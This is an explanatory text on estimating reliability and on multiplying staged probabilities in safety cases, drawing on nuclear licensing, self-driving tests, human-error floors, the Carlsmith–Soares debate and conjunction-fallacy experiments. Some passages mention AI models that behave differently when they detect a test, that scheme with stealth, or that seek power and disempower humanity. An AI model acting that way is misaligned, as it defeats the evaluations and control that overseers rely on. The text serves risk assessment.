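The backup claim cuts the bound by a factor of 500, even though it is a hundred times weaker than the main claim. But the expert must be nearly certain of the backup claim. If the expert is only 99.9% sure, the remaining 0.1% could again mean constant failure, and the bound rises to about 0.1%.

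The licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s shows that a modest reliability claim can be enough. The reactor has a software-based protection system and a simpler hardware system, and either can protect it alone. The original requirement was that the software fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant's safety case found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the engineers could claim higher reliability for the hardware system. The regulators accepted the weaker figure, and later statistical tests of the software supported it with high confidence.

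Bishop and colleagues point out that nobody said how confident the assessors were in either figure, or how confident they needed to be. A shared cause could also still disable both systems. Their different technologies make this less likely, but an error in the plant's safety requirements could affect both the software and the hardware.

### How failure-free use changes the bound

The 1% bound comes from the worst case, a system that always fails, which a single success rules out. In conservative Bayesian inference, which builds on this, the assessor states only the beliefs she can defend, such as 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.0005. The method then takes every set of detailed beliefs that fits this statement, updates each one on the test results, and gives the worst answer.

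After n successes, the doubtful 1% does the most damage if it sits at a failure rate z that is high enough to matter but low enough for the system to have passed the tests. The expert's probability of failure next time is then

[y(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + z(1 − z)ⁿx] / [(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + (1 − z)ⁿx],

where z takes the value that makes the result largest. After 50 successes, this value is about 2%. A system that fails 2% of the time would pass 50 tests in a row a little over a third of the time, so the tests haven't ruled it out. A system that fails half the time would almost never pass them.

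The table shows the bounds that Bishop and colleagues calculated for a claimed rate of 0.05%. In the last column, the expert also gives a 50% probability that the system has no faults.

| Successes with no failure | 90% confident in the claim | 99% confident | 99% confident, including 50% for no faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 1.05% | 1.02% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.30% | 0.28% |
| 10 | 0.42% | 0.085% | 0.060% |
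| 50 | 0.13% | 0.057% | 0.032% |
| 1,000 | 0.054% | 0.050% | 0.019% |

Fifty successes lower the 99% confident expert's bound on the probability of failure from 1.05% to 0.057%, close to the rate she claimed. Most of that reassurance comes from what she believed before the tests, since Laplace's estimate after the same 50 successes is 1/52, or 1.9%. A reviewer should therefore first ask where the 99% came from.

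In the first two columns, no number of successes can bring the bound below 0.05%. The expert has said nothing about smaller failure rates, so the method assumes that the true rate is no lower. Bishop and colleagues think real experts would find this too pessimistic and would be more comfortable giving a probability that the system is perfect than estimating a minute failure rate. A simple filter might be perfect, but it is much harder to argue that a large language model has no faults.

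The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is false if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. And it assumes that someone would notice every failure, so it doesn't hold for a filter when nobody spots its misses.

### Flight hours and fatality-free miles

Without prior confidence in a system, testing can fall far short of establishing a tiny probability of failure. In aircraft, for example, a critical failure should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby note that after n hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of getting through another n hours is only about 50%. Testing alone would therefore take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years, and more than a century even with 1,000 aircraft on test.

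If engineers start out 95% confident that the software has no critical faults, n failure-free hours can support a prediction of about 10n more. Regulators also initially need assurance only for the first few aircraft and the first few months, not for the aircraft's whole working life, and the experience from those months supports the next prediction. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that 10,000 hours of testing might then be adequate.

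Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, work through the numbers for self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. To be 95% confident that a car is at least as safe as that, a standard statistical test requires 275 million miles without a fatality. For conservative Bayesian inference, the requirement depends on how confident the assessor was beforehand that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers:

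- with 90% prior confidence, 69 million miles
- with 10% prior confidence, 476 million miles.

The likelihood ratio explains the difference. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who starts at 90% has odds of 9 to 1, so needs a ratio of only about 2. Driving 69 million miles without a fatality gives that ratio, because a car a hundred times safer than the human rate would do so 99% of the time and a car at the human rate 47% of the time. An assessor who starts at 10% has odds of 1 to 9, so needs a ratio of 171.

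The advantage disappears once a fatality has occurred. With one fatality so far and a stricter target of 4.12 fatalities per billion miles, the conservative method requires 3.88 billion miles even with 90% prior confidence. A method that treats every rate as equally plausible beforehand requires 1.15 billion.

Zhao and colleagues also set a minimum of 10⁻¹⁵ per mile for the fatality rate, because a tyre or an engine can fail on a motorway even if the car's software is perfect. Most clipping limits used in forecasting have no such physical reason.

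AI developers update their models often, and tests of the old version don't automatically apply to the new one. Suppose the old version of a car has driven the 69 million miles, and an engineer is 99% confident that the new version is no more dangerous. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the new version then needs about 19 million fatality-free miles of its own. If she is only 80% confident, it needs about 170 million, which is more than an entirely new car would need if she started out 90% confident that it was safe. A developer that replaces its model every few months may therefore never accumulate enough use of any one version, unless it has strong grounds to believe that each update is at least as safe as the last.

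In all these worst-case calculations, the beliefs that give the worst answer to one question may not give the worst answer to another. Zhao and colleagues warn that an analyst who finds the beliefs that give the worst average failure rate, then reuses them to calculate confidence that the failure rate is below a given limit, can get too optimistic a result.

### Floors for human error in nuclear plants

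When something goes wrong in a nuclear plant, operators usually have several chances to fix it. A risk analyst estimates the probability that they fail at each one and multiplies the estimates. If each probability is 1%, the chance of failing three times is one in a million, and the chance of failing five times is one in 10 billion. Many engineers find it hard to believe that a tired crew under stress could be so reliable.

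*Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (Kolaczkowski, Forester and colleagues, 2005), a guide prepared for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, introduced a floor for the combined probability of all the human errors in one accident sequence. This probability should not fall below about 0.00001 unless the analyst can justify a lower value, a recommendation quoted in *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA* (Presley, Parry and colleagues, 2016). The floor is needed because analysts can rarely rule out other causes that would make several actions fail together, "such as even a heart attack". Later guidance sometimes lowered the floor to 0.000001.

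This floor applies to the product, not to the estimates for single errors, because the doubt is about whether the errors are independent. Its value of 0.00001 is a judgement. If 1 operator in 300 has a heart attack each year, the chance that a particular operator has one in a particular hour is about 1 in 2.6 million. That is well below the floor, so other shared causes have to justify most of the 0.00001.

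Presley and colleagues describe crews who form one mistaken picture of a plant's condition and then get several responses wrong because of it. Operators trained on a simulator that differs from the real plant can all learn the same mistake. Distractions can also arrive faster than a crew can deal with them. A review of 35 events at nuclear plants found that most involved 6 to 12 failures that weren't significant individually.

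The floor also helps keep sequences from being discarded too early. Software for these analyses drops sequences whose probability is below a cut-off, so one with an unjustifiably low product can be dropped before a reviewer sees it. Presley and colleagues think the original guide may have included the floor mainly to prompt another look for dependence, but analysts have often treated it as an absolute limit.

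If a probability floor is treated as an absolute limit, adding the probabilities of several sequences can count the same risk more than once. Presley and colleagues give an example with two sequences that start with the same event and share two of their three human errors. A floor of 0.00001 for each gives a combined probability of 0.00002. But if the floor represents a heart attack that would prevent both responses, this total counts one heart attack twice, and the correct total is 0.00001.

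The floor can also distort priorities. A sequence in which the crew has five chances to recover gets the same probability as one with two, so the analysis no longer shows where extra training would help most. And because the floor stands for unknown causes, the plant's managers can't use it to find something to fix. Presley and colleagues recommend against letting an arbitrary limit settle a decision by itself when the limit is close to the threshold for acceptable risk.

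The NRC guide says analysts normally shouldn't count on "heroic" actions, such as entering an area of extreme radiation, or on actions for which the crew has no procedure or training. An AI developer could apply the same rule to emergency plans. If nobody has practised shutting the system down, the developer shouldn't multiply the estimated risk by another 1% to account for the shutdown plan.

### Multiplying the steps of an attack

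A risk model for AI misuse can split an attack into steps and multiply together the attacker's chances of success at each step. Suppose a cyberattack has five steps and attackers succeed at each one 10% of the time on average. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds once in 100,000 attempts.

Attackers differ in skill, however, and a skilled attacker is better at every step. Suppose that 1% of them succeed at each step 90% of the time and the rest about 9.2% of the time. The average for each step is still 10%, but the whole attack now succeeds with probability

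0.01 × 0.9⁵ + 0.99 × 0.092⁵ ≈ 0.59%.

That is about 590 times the first figure, and nearly all of it comes from the skilled 1%. With 100,000 attempts a year, the company should expect about 590 successful attacks instead of one.

The analyst can avoid this error by estimating each step only for attackers who have completed the earlier ones. In this example, almost everyone who gets through the first four steps is skilled, so the right probability for the fifth is close to 90%. An expert asked how often attackers succeed at step five may say 10%, which would be correct for attackers in general.

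Help from an AI model is another shared cause. If the model raises the chance of success at each of five steps from 10% to 15%, the product of those chances rises by a factor of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. An evaluation that tests the steps separately and finds only a small improvement in each could easily miss the combined increase.

An estimate of zero for one step needs particular care. Suppose a model fails at the fourth step in all 50 of a developer's tests. Laplace's estimate would put the model's success rate at 1/52 instead of 0, but even that may be the wrong number to multiply, because the analyst needs the probability that the attacker completes the step. A skilled attacker can do it without the model, buy the missing tool from somebody else, or find a route that skips the step. The 50 failures are good evidence about the model working alone, but the analyst also needs evidence about the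 people who might use it.

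## Does dividing an argument into stages bias the result?

Splitting an attack into five steps can change the probability people assign to it, even though it doesn't make the attack any less likely to succeed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), named one version of this problem the "multiple stage fallacy". In this fallacy, someone divides an event into stages, gives each a moderate probability, multiplies the probabilities, and concludes that the event is very unlikely.

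The usual example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, he listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination for president. With a 50% chance at each, Trump's overall chance was 1/64, or about 2%. Trump won. Yudkowsky objects to the way of reaching such a number. The win alone doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because events with a probability of 2% sometimes happen.

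### Where staged estimates go wrong

Max Harms, in *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, quotes Yudkowsky's list of three errors, one of which is failing to condition each stage on the earlier ones. A forecaster has to estimate the probability of the sixth stage assuming that the first five have happened, which is hard to imagine properly. For example, a candidate who has survived five stages is probably a better campaigner than the forecaster thought at the start, so his chance at the sixth should be well above 50%. The skilled attackers in the previous section raised the later probabilities in the same way.

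People also avoid probabilities near 1. For a claim about the future, 90% can sound overconfident and 70% sensible, and the difference compounds when the probabilities of the stages are multiplied.

| Probability given to each stage | Product of three stages | Product of six stages |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 70% | 34% | 12% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% |

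If the evidence justifies 90% for each of six stages but a forecaster writes 70% out of modesty, her combined probability is 12% instead of 53%. The 99% ceiling in the earlier case with 20 claims made the result too low in the same way.

The remaining error is to ignore other routes to the conclusion. If the six stages guarantee the event but the event could also happen another way, the product of their probabilities is only a lower limit on the event's probability, as it was for subclaims. If the event needs all six stages but might not follow from them, the product is an upper limit.

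### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known staged argument about AI is in Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It estimates, premise by premise, the chance that by 2070 AI systems will seize power from humanity and so cause an existential catastrophe (the destruction of humanity's long-term potential). Nate Soares of MIRI gave his own quick estimates for the same premises in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true.

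| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build very capable AI systems that make plans and understand what power would do for them | 65% | 85% |
| They have strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 100% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 90% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
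| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| Product | 5% | 69% |

Carlsmith treated his numbers as tentative. His low and high estimates for the premises gave products of about 1% and about 40%, and he said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also treated 5% as a lower limit, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. For instance, someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

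In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He didn't give new numbers for the premises, but small increases would have been enough. Raising each of the first five by a seventh of its value, or 6 to 11 percentage points, brings the product to 10%.

Soares had objected that Carlsmith's 5% might come mostly from the multi-stage method. He argued that if people try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n stages, the answer tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 1.6% for six stages and 12.5% for three, and 5% lies between them.

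Carlsmith knew of the problem and had included a version with three premises in an appendix. He gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, for a product of 4.6%. If a habit of choosing middling numbers had produced his original answer, merging the premises should have raised it considerably, and it didn't. But this is weak evidence, because he deliberately kept the two versions consistent and was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. In the Alignment Newsletter, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah reported assigning his own probabilities to the six premises without looking at Carlsmith's. He got 3%, and later thought about 4% would be better. That doesn't answer Soares either, since the same six stages could bias two people in the same direction.

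In an appendix, Carlsmith also restated the argument in terms of humanity's survival and got a probability of about 95%. Soares pointed out that this version has the opposite structure. Humanity survives if any one of the premises about danger is false, so the argument lists alternative ways to survive, and six alternatives at 50% each give a survival probability of 63/64, or about 98%. The same effect made the total risk look high when each of 40 pathways was given a minimum probability.

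Soares thought a fairer test would be an argument in which *survival* needs several things to go right. His examples were at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research community that takes alignment seriously and is good at it. (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend.) With illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, humanity's chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith replied that this depends on whether survival requires all three. If humanity had a 20% chance when at least one was missing, the total would be 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.2, or 38%.

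Carlsmith and Soares agreed that some arguments need several separate things to be true. Carlsmith's example was the prediction that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. He thought the argument for AI catastrophe needs at least three claims that a reasonable person could doubt separately: that advanced AI arrives, that alignment is hard, and that people fail at it with fatal results. If one underlying cause links several premises, he would make that cause a separate premise. Soares thought more things had to be true for survival than for catastrophe.

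### What the stages reveal about a disagreement

The premises in the table show where Carlsmith and Soares disagree, which we couldn't tell from their overall estimates of 5% and 69%. Soares's product is about 13 times Carlsmith's. The third and fifth premises together account for a factor of 5.3, and the other four for a factor of only 2.5.

Much of the argument about the fifth premise concerns warning shots, smaller AI disasters that might frighten people into acting. Soares doubts there would be one, because he thinks few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage but couldn't kill everybody. He also expects governments to waste any warning they get, noting that after Covid-19 they still hadn't banned experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this example "fairly compelling", but thought that if an AI system killed 50 million people, governments would respond with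 research bans and intense international cooperation. People can investigate these claims more easily than a bare estimate of 5%.

Dividing an argument into stages also limits how probable a reader can consistently think its conclusion is, because a conjunction is no more probable than its least probable part. A reader who accepts Carlsmith's 40% for the third premise can't give the full six-premise scenario more than 40%. Soares rejected that number, as he had to in order to give the full scenario 69%.

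In defence of his method, Carlsmith also argues that compressing an argument into one or two premises can hide how many things it requires, and that a bias in one way of estimating doesn't show that another way is better.

### The exchange over Bentham's Bulldog

A more recent exchange began with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and listed five ways humanity might escape. Harms quotes his figures.

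| Way to escape | Chance that it works | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training aligns them well enough | 70% | 30% |
| More sophisticated alignment methods succeed | 70% | 30% |
| Near misses lead people to shut the AI down | 60% | 40% |
| The AI isn't able to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% |

The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. The blogger considers himself an optimist but finds this figure alarming. He thinks his readers are much more likely to die because of a misaligned superintelligence than in a car crash.

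He had expected to be accused of the multiple stage fallacy. He agreed that people can make almost anything look improbable by adding stages, but said they can also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. He said he had explicitly assumed at each step that the earlier escapes had failed. He also thought his argument differed from Silver's forecast, because a candidate who had passed three stages would very likely pass the rest, whereas disaster would still be far from certain if ordinary training left a system misaligned.

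Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied that saying "given the earlier failures" isn't enough. One of the blogger's reasons for trusting ordinary training is that reinforcement learning steers a model towards behaviour people like. The blogger then lists reinforcement learning again among the reasons why more sophisticated methods would succeed, even though the argument has by that point already assumed that reinforcement learning wasn't enough.

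An invented calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose there is a 60% chance that alignment is easy, in which case each of the two approaches has a 95% chance of working. If it is hard, each has a 32.5% chance. Averaged over both possibilities, each approach works 70% of the time, as the blogger says. But the chance that both fail is

0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.675² = 18.4%,

instead of 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. The failure of ordinary training is strong evidence that alignment is hard, so the second approach then has only a 39% chance of working. The total risk rises from 2.6% to 5.3%. The blogger could answer that his second 70% already allows for this because better methods would start with a higher chance, and nobody can tell from the number alone whether it does.

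Harms also asked why these stages were separate, and suggested merging them into one with a 91% chance of success. Merging them doesn't by itself change the total, because the two 70% figures already imply 91%. But someone asked only whether developers will solve alignment in time might well say 70%, which would make the total 8.6%.

The 2.6% could be right for the scenario in the table and still be a poor estimate of the total danger, because it leaves out other routes to disaster. The blogger gave an 8% chance to a catastrophe in which people misuse AI, about three times his figure for misaligned AI. Harms added that humans might gradually lose out to AI systems in economic competition, or that a single rogue system might succeed even if most were aligned.

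Harms criticized the 60% figure for near misses by dividing the scenario into five stages: the AI has to be frightening, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. He quoted the blogger's own remark that five stages at 80% each come to about one in three. But these stages are also linked, because people who have just fought a frightening AI are more likely to support a ban. If 33% is too low for that reason, Harms has made the error he was criticizing.

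He would prefer two stages: whether anyone builds superintelligence, and whether the result is fine if they do. This reduces the bias towards very small probabilities but does not remove it. A reader who answers 50% to both questions gets a 25% chance of disaster, mainly because there are two questions.

### Errors that point in opposite directions

Carlsmith and the blogger multiplied probabilities to estimate the chance of disaster, whereas in a safety case the product is the chance of safety. The same habit of choosing middling probabilities for each stage therefore makes disaster seem less likely in their arguments and more likely in a safety case.

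| What the stages lead to | Stage probabilities too low | Stage probabilities too high |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster | Risk looks too small (false comfort) | Risk looks too large (false alarm) |
| Safety | Confidence looks too low (false alarm) | Confidence looks too high (false comfort) |

Suppose the right probability for each of six stages is 90%, which gives a product of 53%. An assessor who assigns 80% to each stage gets 26%, and one who assigns 95% gets 74%. Assigning 80% halves the apparent risk if the stages lead to disaster, but if they are the subclaims of a safety case, the same error may lead a company to hold back a system that deserved more confidence.

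Harms gives an example of a false alarm. To survive superintelligence for a century, humanity has to survive each of 100 years. Someone who knows nothing special about any one year might give each a survival probability of 99%, which seems generous, and conclude that humanity has a 63% chance of dying out.

One safety case can contain both kinds of argument. In Google DeepMind's case about scheming, stealth and situational awareness are steps towards disaster, so underestimating how likely a model is to have either ability makes the system look safer. If the same case also includes a product of the probabilities that several necessary safeguards will work, underestimating those probabilities makes the system look more dangerous. The two errors won't necessarily cancel, so a reviewer should note beside each product whether an underestimate makes the system look safer or more dangerous.

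Omissions also work in opposite directions: a missing route to harm gives false comfort, and a missing protection gives a false alarm.

### Experiments on conjunctions and missing branches

Psychologists have tested how well people judge compound events without doing the multiplication. Maya Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events*, let people choose between bets on drawing coloured marbles from a bag, replacing each marble after the draw. The probabilities of three of the bets were very close:

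- drawing a red marble once, from a bag in which half are red (50%)
- drawing red seven times in a row, from a bag in which 90% are red (48%)
- drawing red at least once in seven tries, from a bag in which 10% are red (52%).

Most people preferred betting on seven reds in a row to betting on the single draw, and preferred the single draw to betting on at least one red in seven tries. They chose the less likely bet both times. They seem to have started from the 90% or 10% chance of red on each draw and adjusted too little, which makes a conjunction look too probable and a list of alternatives look too improbable.

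Bar-Hillel's finding is consistent with Yudkowsky's concern. Her participants knew the exact chance of each draw but combined the chances badly, an error that multiplying would correct. Yudkowsky is worried about people who multiply correctly but start with stage probabilities that are too low. The same person could make both mistakes, placing too much confidence in a long safety case after reading it through and too little after scoring it subclaim by subclaim.

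In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people sometimes rate a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts, an error they called the conjunction fallacy. They described a woman called Linda as outspoken, bright and concerned about social justice, then asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second option can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it.

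Some of the students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Another experiment avoids that problem because nobody saw both options. At a forecasting conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked some of the 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked the others about a Soviet invasion of Poland *and* a complete suspension of relations. The geometric mean of the answers was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made the story more believable even though it required more to happen. A detailed account of how a safeguard will stop an attack could have the same effect on a reviewer.

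Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied what happens when an analyst leaves out part of a fault tree, a branching diagram of the ways a system can fail. Their tree showed why a car might not start. It had six branches for causes such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. They asked some students to divide 100 failures among these branches. Other students got a tree with three of the six branches missing, so the failures from those branches belonged under "all other problems".

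| Tree | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|
| Full tree | 7.8% | – |
| Without starting system, ignition and vandalism | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Without battery, fuel system and other engine problems | 22.7% | 61.1% |

The last column adds up the shares that students with the full tree gave to the missing branches and to "all other problems". Students with the shorter trees moved less than a third of the missing failures to "all other problems". Professional mechanics also failed to notice how much was missing. When Fischhoff and colleagues split one branch into two, people gave its causes a larger total share.

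The students may have trusted whoever drew the diagram to include the main causes. A reviewer has the same reason to trust a developer's list of hazards, and may therefore be too confident in the sideclaim that the list is complete. The assessor of the company's safety case made this mistake when she overlooked calendar invitations.

None of these experiments involved safety cases, which are much more complex than marbles and cars. The experiments show which errors to expect, but not how much an assessor should adjust a particular estimate.

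### Comparing the whole with the parts

Because direct and staged estimates tend to go wrong for different reasons, an assessor can use each to check the other. She first writes down a probability for the top claim, then estimates the subclaims, multiplies, and looks for the reason for any gap between the two results. Ideally, someone else makes the direct estimate, since a person who remembers one answer can adjust the other to match. Asking for counts rather than percentages can also help. When Tversky and Kahneman asked how many of 100 men had had a heart attack, and how many were both over 55 and had had one, 25% of people gave the second group the larger number, compared with 65% when the question asked for percentages.

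When two versions of the same argument give different probabilities, the difference doesn't show which estimate is wrong. Soares got 77% from Carlsmith's three-premise version and 69% from the six-premise one, and took the difference as a sign that his estimates for the six premises were too low. His estimates for the three premises could equally have been too high, because the shorter version makes some of the argument's requirements easier to overlook.

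Suppose the assessor of the company's AI assistant thinks there is a 90% chance that it won't leak customer records. She then assigns 90% to the filter, 90% to the code reviewer, 95% to the lack of an internet connection and 90% to the sideclaim that there are no other ways out. The product is 69%, so she has to explain why it is 21 percentage points lower than her first estimate.

She should first check that each probability is conditional on the earlier stages succeeding. Because the same team set up the filter and the reviewer, the probability that both work is 83% instead of 81%, which raises the product to 71%.

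Next, she considers whether the assistant might keep the records in even if part of the argument fails. If x is the probability of no leak in that case, her two estimates agree only if

0.90 = 0.71 + 0.29x,

which makes x about 66%. That is hard to defend, because a broken filter handling thousands of records a day would soon let one through. A failure of the sideclaim might be less serious if the assistant hardly ever uses the route that everyone overlooked. After going through the possible failures one by one, she settles on 20%, which gives a total of 77%.

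Finally, she checks whether she avoided any numbers near 1. She wrote 95% for the missing connection because it sounded modest, but an engineer now shows her network settings that justify 99.5%. This raises the total to 79%. She finds no other reason to raise it, so she concludes that her original 90% was too high. Most of the remaining doubt concerns the filter, the code reviewer and the possibility of another way out, so those are the parts to test next.
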